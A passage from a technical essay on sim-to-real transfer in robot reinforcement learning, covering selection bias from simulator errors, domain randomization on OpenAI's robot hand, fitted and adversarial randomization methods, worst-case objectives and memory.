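A calculation shows when averaging over simulators removes the bias and when it doesn't. Suppose a walking robot can choose among 100 risky gaits, which depend on violent foot contacts that simulators predict badly. Each has a true reward of 10, and the simulator's error on each is random, with mean zero and standard deviation 2. The robot also has one safe gait, a slow walk whose true reward of 12 the simulator predicts exactly. The robot should choose the safe gait.

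Part of the error may be common to all the simulators. Let $\sigma_s$ be the standard deviation of this shared part and $\sigma_u$ that of the part that differs independently from one simulator to the next. With $N$ risky gaits and $n$ simulators, the best-looking risky gait has an expected score of

$$10 + m_N\sqrt{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_u^2/n},$$

where $m_N$ is the expected largest value among $N$ draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* compares several ways to compute this number. It is about 2.51 for 100 draws, 3.85 for ten thousand and 4.86 for a million.

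In the table, rows marked "none" have no shared error ($\sigma_s = 0$, $\sigma_u = 2$), and rows marked "1" have some ($\sigma_s = 1$, $\sigma_u = 1.73$). A single simulator has the same total error of 2 in both cases, since $1^2 + 1.73^2 \approx 4 = 2^2$.

| Risky gaits | Simulators | Shared error | Expected score of best risky gait | Chance that a risky gait beats the safe one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
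| 100 | 1 | none | 15.0 | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 16 | none | 11.3 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 16 | 1 | 12.7 | 97% |
| 100 | unlimited | 1 | 12.5 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 16 | none | 11.9 | 27% |
| 1,000,000 | 16 | none | 12.4 | over 99.9% |

With one simulator, the best risky gait appears to earn 15, so the optimizer chooses it, but it earns only 10 on the robot. Averaging over 16 simulators with independent errors cuts the standard deviation of the error from 2 to 0.5, and the optimizer almost always chooses the safe gait.

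When simulators share part of their error, 16 of them are not enough, and adding more will not fix this. Averaging removes the errors specific to each simulator but leaves each gait's shared error unchanged, and among 100 gaits the largest shared error is usually more than 2. Even with unlimited simulators, about 30 risky gaits are enough for the highest-scoring one to look better on average than the safe gait.

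The last two rows show the effect of a stronger search. The errors are independent again, but with more candidates, some gaits benefit from errors in most of the 16 simulators at once. With ten thousand gaits, the expected score of the best one is still just below 12, but a risky gait wins in more than a quarter of cases. With a million gaits, a risky one almost always wins.

Using more simulators can make up for this if their errors are independent. Keeping the best risky gait below 12 on average takes 7 simulators for 100 gaits, 15 for ten thousand and 24 for a million. The number of simulators needed grows slowly because $m_N$ is never larger than $\sqrt{2\ln N}$.

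### What the example assumes

The example counts independent candidates, but reinforcement learning changes one policy gradually, and similar policies have similar errors. A million training updates therefore do not produce a million independent gaits. However, learning moves toward higher return, including return that comes from an error, rather than sampling gaits blindly. The number of gaits in the example represents the strength of the search, not the number of training steps.

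A normal distribution probably understates the simulator errors that policies exploit. It makes an error of ten standard deviations practically impossible, but a fault in a contact solver can produce one. Suppose a glitch adds 50 points to a risky gait in just one of 16 simulators. The gait's average rises by about 3.1 to 13.1, which beats the safe gait. Scoring each gait by its lowest score across the simulators would remove this particular gait, but the resulting policy would be more cautious.

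The most important assumption is that all risky gaits truly earn 10. Any difference in their simulated rewards is then an error, and the optimizer can't find a risky gait that is truly better than the others. Smith and Winkler reported in a 2007 correction that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), which studies AI systems that repeatedly select their own best-scoring modifications, gives a formula that fits the gait example as well. If $h^2$ is the share of the variance in the scores that reflects true differences, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores, the best-looking candidate overstates its true value by

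$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\, m_N.$$

Suppose the true returns of the 100 risky gaits also varied, with a standard deviation of 2 around 10. Half of the variance in scores would then come from true returns, and $\sigma$ would be 2.83. With a single simulator, the best-looking gait would score about 17.1 and truly earn about 13.5. Its score would still be 3.5 points too high, but it would be the right choice because it beats the safe gait. A large bias in the score therefore doesn't always lead to a bad choice. The choice goes wrong when errors vary more among the candidates than true returns do, as in Kadian and colleagues' first comparison of navigation policies, where simulated success hardly predicted success on the robot.

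### Why shared errors escape the check

The simulation optimization bias compares a sample of simulators with the family they come from, and it does not measure the distance between the family and reality. In the example with shared error, the bias falls to about 0.2 with 16 simulators and to zero with unlimited simulators, but the risky gait still looks about 2.5 points better than it is. SPOTA would find a small gap and stop, because every reference policy trains under the same shared error and nothing in that training favors the safe gait.

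Muratore and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate assumes the family covers the real system, which nobody can guarantee for a physical robot. Their Cart-Pole experiment may have violated this assumption. All the policies, including the randomized ones, did worse on the real machine than in simulation, and the gap was larger than on the Ball-Balancer. The researchers blame effects between the rail and a badly worn plastic gear that they had not modeled, an omission that counts as a structural error.

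Disagreement among the simulators does not reveal a shared error either. In the example, a risky gait's scores in different simulators have a standard deviation of 1.73 whether the shared error is 0, 1 or 10. This also limits a remedy that takes less work than adding simulators. *Regret Minimization with Noisy Observations* (2022) proves that picking the highest noisy value can be far worse than the best possible rule, even when the noise is unbiased, and proposes subtracting an allowance from each option's value based on how noisy it is. Subtracting 5 points from every risky gait's score would protect the robot in the single-simulator case. But setting the allowance requires knowing the size of the error, and the spread between simulators shows only the part they do not share.

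Statistical decision-making has the same problem when a model has the wrong form. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, built artificial data on assigning refugees to cities so that no assignment could raise employment above that of a random one. They then applied a published method that fits a model to past data, optimizes the assignments against it, and estimates the benefit from model predictions, which gave an estimated gain of about 60%.

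Bastani and colleagues also show that unlimited data does not solve the problem if the model's form is wrong. Judging the result with a second model fitted to separate data does not solve it either, because both models are wrong in the same way. For a robot, the equivalent would be to test a finished policy on fresh simulators from the training family. This test can detect a policy that overfits the particular simulators it was trained on, but not one that exploits an error shared by the whole family.

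Measurements on the real robot can supply the missing information. *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (Muratore, Eilers and colleagues, 2020) describes a later method that trains a policy in randomized simulators, runs it on the robot, and uses the real return to choose new ranges for the simulator's parameters before training again. If a policy scores well only in simulation, its low real return counts against the ranges that produced it. The method worked on a swinging pendulum and on a robot arm that catches a ball in a cup. Shifting the ranges can compensate for an effect missing from the simulator, but it cannot add that effect to the simulator's equations.

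## Randomizing the parameters of one simulator

To randomize a simulator's parameters, an engineer lists the quantities the simulator may have wrong and gives each one a range. The engineer then trains a policy on values from those ranges and tests it on the robot. If the policy fails, the engineer changes the ranges and trains again. OpenAI's work on a robot hand documents each step and how the robot performed when the team left out some of the randomization.

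### Setting the ranges for a robot hand

*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes a policy trained for the Shadow Dexterous Hand, a five-fingered hand whose 20 motors pull on tendons. The hand has to turn a block on its palm to a target orientation, and a new target appears each time it succeeds. A run on the real hand ends when the block falls, when 80 seconds pass without the block reaching the target, or after 50 targets.

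Andrychowicz and colleagues simulated the hand in MuJoCo and knew the model was only approximate. It turned the joints directly instead of pulling tendons, and it treated every contact as rigid although real fingertips deform. They first calibrated what they could by moving each real finger through a few minutes of test motions, replaying the same commands in the simulator, and adjusting 264 values to bring the simulated joint angles closer to the real ones. Many of these values became the centers of the randomization ranges. The team found that the centers had to be physically reasonable even with heavy randomization.

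The table lists some of what they varied.

| Quantity | Variation | Redrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the block | 0.95 to 1.05 times the calibrated value | every run |
| Masses of the block and the hand's links | 0.5 to 1.5 times | every run |
| Surface friction | 0.7 to 1.3 times | every run |
| Damping in the joints | 0.3 to 3 times | every run |
| Strength of the motors' response | 0.75 to 1.5 times | every run |
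| Gravity, in each direction | normal error, standard deviation 0.4 m/s² | every run |
| Motor delay | none or about 80 milliseconds, with even odds for each motor | every run |
| Measured position of the block | normal error of 5 mm, plus another of 1 mm | the first every run, the second every step |
| Random pushes on the block | probability between 0.1% and 10% per step | probability every run, pushes at random steps |

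Mass and friction stay fixed within a run because they barely change while a real hand turns a block. A policy with memory can therefore infer some of these values during the run.

MuJoCo had no parameters for some real effects, so the team wrote small models of them and randomized these models. One model imitates the slack in the tendons, which lets a motor turn a little before the finger moves. Another freezes the reported position of a fingertip for a second, as happens when the tracking cameras lose sight of a marker. The random pushes stand in for the remaining unmodeled effects.

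The team also withheld signals that it could not simulate well from the policy. The hand has touch sensors in its fingertips, but their readings depend on air pressure and temperature as well as touch. The policy got the positions of the fingertips and the block instead. Leaving out a sensor gives the policy less information, but it also removes simulated readings whose errors the policy could learn to rely on.

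### Removing the randomizations group by group

Training used 6,144 processor cores and eight graphics processors, which produced about two years of simulated experience per hour. Without randomization, the policy learned the task in about three simulated years, or an hour and a half of real time. With everything randomized, it took about 100 simulated years, or 50 hours of real time, to reach the same performance.

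To measure the benefit of the extra time, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained one policy with every randomization, one with none, and three that each left out one group of randomizations. They then ran each policy ten times on the real hand, alternating between policies in case the hand changed during the tests.

| Randomization during training | Median targets reached | Mean | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|
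| All | 13 | 18.8 | 50 |
| All except sensor noise | 8.5 | 15.1 | 45 |
| All except the physical quantities | 2 | 3.5 | 7 |
| All except the added effects (slack, delays, pushes and so on) | 2 | 3.5 | 16 |
| None | 0 | 1.1 | 6 |

The added effects mattered about as much as the masses and friction. They include both new physics and plain disturbances, so the comparison doesn't show which helped. Sensor noise looks less important, but in these runs accurate motion-capture cameras tracked the block. With ordinary cameras, which measure the block's position less precisely, dropping the noise lowered the median from 11.5 to 3.5.

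Each row is a single trained policy, and the fully randomized one scored from 1 to 50, so small differences in the table mean little. The gap between 13 and 0 is much harder to dismiss as noise, though ordinary mismatch between simulator and reality could explain it as well as exploitation could. Randomization did not close the reality gap, since the fully randomized policy reached a median of 50 targets in simulation and 13 in reality.

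Several of its failures came from things outside the randomized ranges. A block's edge sometimes caught in a screw hole in the hand, but the simulated hand had no screw holes. The team also tried a sphere and managed only a few rotations in a row. They suspect this was because of the screw holes or because they had not randomized any of the settings that govern rolling.

### Letting the ranges grow with the policy

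Setting these ranges by hand took months of trial and error. When the team ran the same 2018 policy on the hand again a year later, its median fell from 13 targets to 2. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) presume that changes to the hand and to the simulator caused the drop. Instead of setting the ranges by hand, they use *automatic domain randomization*, which widens each range as the policy improves.

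Training begins with a single version of the simulated world, set to the calibrated values, so every range has zero width. From then on, about half of the runs are ordinary training runs with values drawn from the current ranges. The others test the edges:

1. The program picks one parameter at random, sets it to the lower or upper end of its range, and draws all the others as usual.
2. It runs the policy and records how many targets it reaches, up to 50.
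3. When an edge has collected 240 results, the program averages them. If the average is at least 20, the edge moves outward by a small fixed step. If it is 10 or less, the edge moves inward. Otherwise it stays.

The program sets each range by how much variation the policy can handle, so nobody has to judge how uncertain each quantity is. By the end of training on the cube, gravity ranged from 6 to 14 m/s², which is wider than any engineer's uncertainty about it, and the cube's mass ranged from 36 to 158 grams. The edge length ranged from 49 to 66 millimeters. Each end of that range had moved about 50 steps, which took at least 12,000 test runs per end.

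Akkaya and colleagues measure the overall width by the average logarithm of the range widths,

$$\mathcal{H} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \log\left(\phi_i^H - \phi_i^L\right),$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters and $\phi_i^L$ and $\phi_i^H$ are the ends of the $i$-th range. An increase of 0.69 means that the typical range has doubled.

The tests used the block and a Rubik's cube. An ordinary program works out the moves for the cube, and the policy carries them out by turning the top face or flipping the whole cube. Each cube test started from a solved cube and asked the hand to scramble it, which takes 43 successful moves and is as hard as solving it. The table gives averages over ten runs per policy on the real hand, and each run stops after 50 successes.

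| Training | Block, in simulation | Block, on the hand | Cube, on the hand | Full scrambles, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set ranges, two weeks | 42.5 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | 40.5 | 13.3 | 3.8 | 0 |
| Automatic ranges, longer and at larger scale | 45.0 | 16.0 | 17.8 | 1 |
| The same, with the widest ranges | 46.7 | 32.0 | 26.8 | 2 |

The cleanest comparison is between the two policies trained for two weeks, which used the same network, settings and computing power. With the block, the policy trained on hand-set ranges did slightly better in simulation but far worse on the real hand. The simulated test drew from the hand-set ranges, so it favored that policy. With the cube, the policies differed by two successes, which is weak evidence.

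The most successful policies trained for months while the team also improved the simulator, the network and the algorithm. The cube project used about 13,000 simulated years. Wider randomization ranges went along with better results on the hand throughout, but so did more training. The hand completed the full scramble in two of ten runs when sensors inside the cube measured how far each face had turned, and in none when the turns also had to be estimated from camera images.

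The paper reports a clearer effect for images. A network trained only on rendered images estimated the cube's orientation from camera pictures. With randomized lighting, colors and camera positions in training, its error was 6.5 degrees on rendered images and 7.8 degrees on real photographs. Without randomization, its error was 4 degrees on rendered images but 129 degrees on photographs, about the same as random guessing.

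### Ranges that are too narrow or too wide

The box from the first section weighs 20 newtons and stands on a table with a friction coefficient of 0.7. If an engineer draws friction between 0.4 and 0.6, the policy never trains on a table like the real one. Widening the range to between 0.4 and 1.0 includes it. But a policy that can't tell the tables apart must then push with more than 20 newtons to move the box on all of them, although about 14 is enough on the real one. With that much force, it is likely to overshoot on most tables.

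Wide ranges also slow learning. Akkaya and colleagues took four sets of ranges that their automatic method had reached at different stages and trained new policies from scratch on each, keeping the ranges fixed. Training took longer with wider ranges, and the run whose ranges grew gradually beat all four. They suspect that with a hard enough task and wide enough ranges, a policy trained from scratch would never succeed often enough to learn. They ran these tests only in simulation.

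It is unclear how fast the required training experience grows with the number of randomized parameters. *Active Domain Randomization* (Mehta, Diaz and colleagues, 2019) cites the hand's learning curves as a sign that the growth is exponential. Those curves come from only five training runs that differ by whole groups of randomizations, which is too few to establish exponential growth. They do show that the required experience can rise more than thirtyfold.

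### Training more on the informative settings

Uniform sampling gives every value in a range equal weight, though a policy learns more from some values than from others. Mehta and colleagues show this in LunarLander, a simple simulation in which a spacecraft has to land softly. They varied only the main engine's strength, from 8 to 20, where the default is 13. Weak engines make the task harder. A policy trained uniformly over the whole range failed with weak engines, while one trained only between 8 and 11 did better over the whole range, including at strengths it was not trained on.

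Engineers rarely know in advance which settings are hard, especially when several parameters interact. *Active Domain Randomization* therefore trains a sampler alongside the policy. (The paper abbreviates the name to ADR, as OpenAI does for its automatic method, but the two work differently.) A group of small networks proposes parameter settings, and their training rule pushes them apart so that they don't all propose the same one. The policy runs in each proposed version and also in a *reference version* with default values. A classifier then looks at the recorded movements and estimates whether they came from a randomized version or from the reference. The sampler's reward for a run $\tau$ is

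$$r = \log D(\text{randomized} \mid \tau),$$

where $D$ is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct answer. The sampler thus earns most where the policy behaves differently from the way it behaves by default. As the policy learns to cope there, the two kinds of run look more alike, the reward falls, and the sampler moves on. In LunarLander it sampled almost evenly for the first 650,000 steps, then concentrated on strong engines, and turned to weak ones once the policy had mastered those.

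This scheme should discourage exploits that depend on the default parameter values. If a trick works only at the default friction, the policy moves visibly differently at other friction values, so the sampler chooses those values more often. The scheme does not help against a trick that works in every version of the simulator, because the runs then look alike.

Mehta and colleagues compared this active sampler with uniform sampling on several tasks. In one, a simulated arm pushes a puck to a target. They trained with the puck's friction and damping between 0.67 and 1 times the default and tested at lower values, where the puck keeps sliding. The active sampler did better in all but one of the test regions. The uniformly trained policy learned good behavior early and later lost it, which the team attributes to the random mix of easy and hard versions. They then tested five policies from each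 method on a small real arm in two tasks, changing the motor torque or the puck's friction by hand. Each method had 125 runs per change. The actively trained policies did as well as the uniformly trained ones or better, and their results varied less.

The sampler also has a weakness, because the classifier detects differences whether or not they make the task usefully harder. In an early LunarLander experiment, the range of engine strengths started at 6. Below about 8 the lander always hits the ground too hard, so the sampler kept proposing engines that no policy could land with, and the policy got worse. Mehta and colleagues consider this useful for diagnosis, because the lopsided sampling exposed the bad range before anybody used a robot. Muratore and colleagues consider the method potentially fragile because the classifier and the policy train at the same time, each changing what the other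 has to learn.

### Fitting the ranges to real data

Neither sampling scheme uses the real robot to choose its ranges. Other methods do, by treating the ranges as something to optimize. If $\phi$ describes the ranges, the problem has two levels:

$$\phi^* = \arg\max_{\phi}\, J_{\text{real}}(\pi_\phi), \qquad \pi_\phi = \arg\max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p_\phi}\big[J(\pi,\xi)\big].$$

The inner problem is ordinary training with domain randomization. The outer problem is to find the ranges $\phi$ that produce the policy with the highest return $J_{\text{real}}$ on the robot. Evaluating each candidate $\phi$ requires a complete training run and some time on the robot.

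In *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019) tested how much the choice of randomization distribution can matter, using a second simulator in place of the real robot. They trained simulated hopping and walking robots in the Dart physics engine, randomizing masses, damping and gravity, and measured the return in MuJoCo. A simple search over the means and spreads of these values raised the return by an average of 102% for the hopper and 80% for the walker, with gains of at least 28% and 19% in each of five repetitions. The search started from a crude distribution that gave every quantity a variance of 1. The gains therefore show that a poor choice of distribution can lower the return considerably, but they are weaker evidence of how much a search would improve on a carefully engineered one.

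SimOpt, published by Yevgen Chebotar and colleagues in 2019, compares movements instead of returns. It runs the current policy on the robot, replays the situation in simulation, and shifts the distribution of parameters to reduce the difference between the two recordings. It then trains a new policy and repeats the process. A recording holds far more information than a single return, but Vuong and colleagues object that matching movements is only a proxy for the actual goal of good performance on the real system.

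Muratore and colleagues compared the two approaches. Their method, BayRn, builds a statistical model of how the return on the robot depends on the ranges. After at least five to ten initial trials, it uses the model to pick the next ranges to try. They first checked it on a simulated pendulum whose masses they knew. Using only returns, BayRn settled on masses within 4% of the correct ones.

They trained 20 policies per method and ran each five times on the real pendulum. Policies trained on the data-sheet values alone failed. BayRn, SimOpt and plain randomization with fixed ranges each had a median above the success threshold, but results with fixed ranges varied much more. Part of that variation arose because the team drew the fixed ranges at random instead of having an engineer choose them.

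SimOpt sometimes settled on extreme parameter values. The next policy trained on them was useless, and its poor recordings led to still worse values. BayRn avoids this loop, though it can't distinguish a policy that failed to transfer from one that never learned the task in simulation. SimOpt couldn't be used on the other task, catching a ball in a cup, because the robot recorded no observations during the motion. BayRn needed only the score that an operator typed in after each throw.

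BayRn's final average parameter values for the pendulum differed from the data sheet by less than 10%. Muratore and colleagues believe that these small differences combined were enough to make the unrandomized policies fail. A well-documented pendulum may therefore need only slight variation around the right center, while OpenAI's hand performed better as its ranges widened. Fitted ranges also reflect the robot's condition on the day of the test, so fitting may not be worthwhile for a machine that wears as quickly as the hand, whose tendons and joints broke repeatedly during the experiments.

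### Exploits that need a particular number

A short calculation shows how much an exploit has to pay to survive parameter randomization. Suppose a trick earns a return $B$ when some parameter lies in a window of width $w$, and $F$ when it doesn't. An honest policy earns $H$ everywhere. If training draws the parameter evenly from a range of width $W$ that contains the window, the trick earns more on average only if

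$$\frac{w}{W} > \frac{H-F}{B-F}.$$

Suppose a trick works only when friction is between 0.48 and 0.52, and friction is sampled uniformly from 0.4 to 1.0. The trick then works in one fifteenth of runs. If a policy that doesn't use the trick earns a reward of 10 and the failed trick earns nothing, the trick must earn more than 150 when it works to be worth using. With a narrower range of 0.45 to 0.55, it would need to earn only more than 25. If the trick also depends on a motor delay that occurs in one run out of ten, the threshold in the wide range rises to 1,500. Randomizing many parameters at once therefore discourages tricks that need precise values far more than randomizing one does.

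The calculation assumes that the policy uses the trick in every run or in none. A policy that can detect the friction, which requires memory, may use the trick only in runs where it increases the reward.

### Exploits that every version keeps

By the same inequality, randomization does nothing against a trick that works in every version, because $w$ then equals $W$ and the trick wins whenever it yields more reward than honest behavior. Errors in the integrator, such as the one that gave Karl Sims's swimming creatures their surplus energy, allow tricks of this kind. An engineer could randomize the time step, which would have the following effect on a mass that bounces once a second under Sims's Euler method.

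| Time step | Energy gained per second |
|---|---|
| 0.005 seconds | 22% |
| 0.01 seconds | 48% |
| 0.02 seconds | 119% |

The gain varies in size but is present in every row, so optimization still leads to the twitch that produces it. Randomizing masses or friction would change even less. The engineer has to replace the integrator to remove the exploit.

Contact errors are less clear-cut, because contact solvers have settings that can be randomized. For the Rubik's cube, Akkaya and colleagues randomized the time step and the two main settings that govern how MuJoCo pushes overlapping bodies apart. This probably protects against tricks that need a particular contact stiffness. When Zhou and colleagues dropped cans into a basket in MuJoCo, the cans flew out far more often with stiffer contacts, so a policy that relied on this would be unreliable across a range of stiffnesses. But every version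 of the simulator still lets bodies overlap a little, separates them by the same rule, computes friction in the same way, and treats each part of the hand as rigid. Randomizing the settings doesn't prevent a trick that relies on one of these assumptions.

Akkaya and colleagues acknowledge this limit for their own algorithm: "Since they are not modeled, ADR cannot randomize them." In one case they corrected the model itself. Each finger has a pair of joints that share a tendon, and on the real hand the joint nearer the palm bends first. The old simulator bent both by about the same amount. The team added the missing tendon and pulleys, recalibrated the joints, and compared policies from the old and new simulators on a simplified cube with only two degrees of freedom. The average number of successful face rotations on the real hand rose from 4.8 to 14.3, with ten runs per policy. The team added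 the tendon and recalibrated the joints at the same time, so the separate effects are unknown, but no random draw of the old parameters would have made one joint bend before the other.

For effects nobody had identified, the team added a disturbance that a list of physical parameters could not produce. At the start of each run, the program creates a small neural network with random weights and never trains it. The network reads the positions of the fingertips and the cube and outputs motor commands, which the program mixes with the policy's own:

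$$a = (1-\alpha)\,a_{\text{policy}} + \alpha\,a_{\text{random}}.$$

A similar network applies forces and torques to the cube, and automatic domain randomization sets how strong they may become. The network stays the same throughout a run and changes for the next one. Unlike random pushes, the disturbances within a run are therefore a consistent function of where the fingers and the cube are, as a real unmodeled effect would be.

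Applying forces generated by random networks could, in principle, prevent more exploits than varying friction or mass. An exploit that needs the solver to respond in exactly one way may fail under an unpredictable force, even if the solver's error is present in every version of the simulator. Akkaya and colleagues found that random networks worked better than opponents trained to make the policy fail, and they credit the greater diversity. However, they measured how well policies transferred from one simulated setting to another, both of which ran in MuJoCo, so a policy that exploited an error in MuJoCo's own equations could have passed the test.

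## Average, worst case and memory: what a policy learns from the family

The randomization ranges determine which versions of a simulator a policy trains in. The training objective determines how the returns from those versions combine into one score, so different objectives can produce different policies from the same versions. Memory also matters, because a policy with memory can behave differently in each version.

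### Three ways to combine the returns

The usual objective is the average return over the family, $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}[J(\pi,\xi)]$. A more cautious objective averages only over the share $\epsilon$ of versions in which the policy does worst:

$$J_{\epsilon}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[J(\pi,\xi)\;\big|\;J(\pi,\xi)\le q_\epsilon(\pi)\big],$$

where $q_\epsilon(\pi)$ is the return that the policy fails to exceed in a share $\epsilon$ of the versions. Statisticians call this quantity the conditional value at risk. With $\epsilon = 1$ it equals the ordinary average. As $\epsilon$ shrinks toward zero it approaches the worst case,

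$$J_{\min}(\pi) = \min_{\xi} J(\pi,\xi).$$

Suppose an engineer has ten equally likely simulators and three candidate plans. Plan A uses a bug in only one simulator, earning 100 there and 0 in the other nine. Plan B exploits no simulator errors and earns 8 in all ten. Plan C uses an error that all ten simulators share and earns 20 in each. Neither the bug nor the shared error exists on the real robot.

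| Plan | Average | Average of the worst five | Worst simulator | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, one simulator's bug | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, honest | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| C, the shared error | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

Between plans A and B, the average selects A and the other two objectives select B. Adding simulators without the bug can make the average select B too. With thirteen simulators and the bug still in only one, plan A averages 7.7, less than plan B. The worst case selects B as long as one simulator lacks the bug.

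Plan C scores highest under every objective. The objectives differ only in how they weigh differences between simulators, and plan C earns the same reward in every simulator. To reject it, the engineer needs a simulator without the error or a trial on the robot.

The worst case also has a weakness, because one faulty simulator can decide which plan wins. Suppose a fault in the tenth simulator makes the task fail there even when the robot does it properly, as when PhysX flung cans out of the basket. Plan B then earns 8 in nine simulators and 0 in the tenth, an average of 7.2. Its worst case is lower than that of a robot that stands still and earns 1 everywhere. Plan B still wins on the average over the worst five simulators, by 6.4 to 1.

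### Training on the worst runs

Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, turned the worst-fraction objective into a training method. (Muratore and colleagues later used it for comparison on their two balancing machines.) They had seen policies that worked only in the simulator they trained in, and they write that "deep networks are remarkably proficient at exploiting any systematic regularities in a simulator". Each round of EPOpt has three steps:

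1. The program draws 240 versions of the simulator and runs the policy once in each.
2. It ranks the runs by return and keeps the lowest share $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ it keeps 24 runs.
3. It adjusts the policy using only those runs.

A trick that works in only a few versions of the simulator produces some of the highest returns. EPOpt trains only on the runs with the lowest returns, so it discards the runs in which the trick worked. This ranking is crude because each version contributes a single run, so a low return can come from a hard version or from an unlucky start.

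Discarding the best runs also makes learning harder, since a policy learns partly by repeating what worked. Training with a small $\epsilon$ from the beginning was unstable, so Rajeswaran and colleagues used all the runs for the first 100 rounds and switched to the smaller share for the last 100.

The experiments used a simulated one-legged hopper in MuJoCo and varied its torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia. The table shows the returns over a grid of these values.

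| Runs used for training | Mean return | Median | 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version only, with central values | 1,710 | 1,323 | 414 |
| All runs ($\epsilon = 1$) | 3,224 | 3,461 | 1,354 |
| Worst half | 3,122 | 3,430 | 1,196 |
| Worst fifth | 3,097 | 3,362 | 1,833 |
| Worst tenth | 3,063 | 3,286 | 2,848 |
| Worst twentieth | 2,889 | 2,939 | 2,633 |

Plain randomization accounts for most of the gain in the mean. Training on only the worst tenth of runs, instead of all of them, lowered the mean and the median by 5% each and more than doubled the 10th percentile. Training on only the worst twentieth lowered all three compared with the worst tenth. The 10th percentile does not rise steadily as $\epsilon$, the fraction of runs used, falls, so small differences between rows mean little.

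Caution reduced performance only a little here, probably because one style of hopping works reasonably well over the whole range. It would reduce performance more in the box example, where a single push strong enough for the roughest table overshoots on the others.

In another test, Rajeswaran and colleagues kept the torso mass fixed during training and varied only the other three quantities. The resulting policy still coped with a broad range of masses, though not as well as one trained on varied masses, so some robustness carried over to a quantity they had not randomized. All of these tests ran in MuJoCo, so they measure protection against wrong parameter values but not against errors in the simulator's equations.

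A broader comparison was less favorable to EPOpt. Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on six simulated control tasks with varied parameters, then tested them inside and outside the training ranges. Ordinary reinforcement learning with varied parameters generalized better than EPOpt overall. EPOpt helped only when they combined it with the PPO algorithm, on tasks with continuous actions, and with one of the two network designs they tried. The hopper result may therefore depend on the learning algorithm used with EPOpt.

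### Training against an adversary

EPOpt still requires an engineer to list the quantities that vary. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, argue that listing them all is infeasible, and that a modeling error acts like an extra force on the robot. Higher friction than the simulator assumes, for example, amounts to an extra force at the feet that opposes their motion. They therefore train a second policy, the *adversary*, which pushes on the robot while it works. If $\pi$ is the robot's policy, $\nu$ the adversary's and $d_t$ the adversary's push at step $t$, the objective is

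$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\nu}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} r(s_t, a_t, d_t)\right], \qquad a_t \sim \pi(s_t),\quad d_t \sim \nu(s_t).$$

The adversary's reward is the negative of the robot's. Training alternates between improving the robot's policy against a fixed adversary and improving the adversary against a fixed robot policy. The engineer chooses where the adversary may push, such as on both feet of a two-legged walker, and the maximum force it may use. This maximum plays a similar role to $\epsilon$ in EPOpt. With no force the method reduces to ordinary training, and with too much the robot can't do its task and learning becomes unstable.

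Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per method on each of five MuJoCo tasks and compared the best ones without any disturbance.

| Task | Ordinary training | Training with an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Half-cheetah (two-legged runner) | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Swimmer | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Two-legged walker | 5,418 | 5,854 |

Without disturbances, the policies trained with an adversary earned about 1% less return than ordinarily trained policies on the swimmer and the hopper, but more on the half-cheetah and the walker. In principle, no policy can beat the best one for the undisturbed task, so ordinary training must have stopped short of the best policy on those last two tasks. The policies trained with an adversary also kept more of their return when the researchers changed the robot's mass and the friction, which had stayed fixed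 during training.

A policy trained against a single adversary can adapt to that adversary's habits instead of becoming robust. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that walks east while an adversary supplies wind from the north or south. If the wind is predictable, the robot learns to lean against it. When the wind stops, the robot still leans and may fall.

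Their remedy is to train several adversaries and pick one at random for each run, so a robot that learns to cancel one is still vulnerable to the others. On simulated hopping and running robots, they found that new adversaries could exploit a policy trained against a single adversary, while a policy trained against a population held up. The population was about as effective as domain randomization, and it avoided a failure they observed there, in which a policy gives up on some versions to do better in others, as Plan A does in the extreme.

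Progress is hard to measure in adversarial training because a high return may only mean that the adversary is weak. Vinitsky and colleagues therefore chose their training settings by testing on a separate set of changed masses and frictions.

Later work deals with the instability of this kind of training. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) proposes training a group of adversaries but updating only those that currently hurt the robot most. Updating the whole group produced a policy that did badly even against the worst adversary in that group. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) cites several reports that a lone adversary can learn faster than the robot and become too aggressive. It proposes dividing the robot's accumulated cost by the accumulated squared size of the disturbance, so that the adversary gains from pushing harder only if the cost grows faster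 than the square of the push.

An adversary can sometimes suppress a simulator exploit even if nobody corrects the underlying error. In the hide-and-seek games, the hiders earned points when the seekers failed, and they ended the box riding by locking every box. But an adversary can use only the forces that the engineer allows, so it can't suppress an exploit that those forces don't disturb. The adversary also optimizes inside the same simulator, so it could find errors of its own, and the robot would then train against disturbances that can't happen in reality.

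### Adding memory

A policy that reacts only to the current state must behave the same way in every version of the simulator. Memory removes this restriction. In the box example, a robot with memory could push gently at first and increase the force until the box moves. If the 20-newton box starts to slide at 8 newtons, the friction coefficient is 0.4, and if it starts at 14, the coefficient is 0.7. The robot can then push with the right force for that table instead of using more than 20 newtons on every table.

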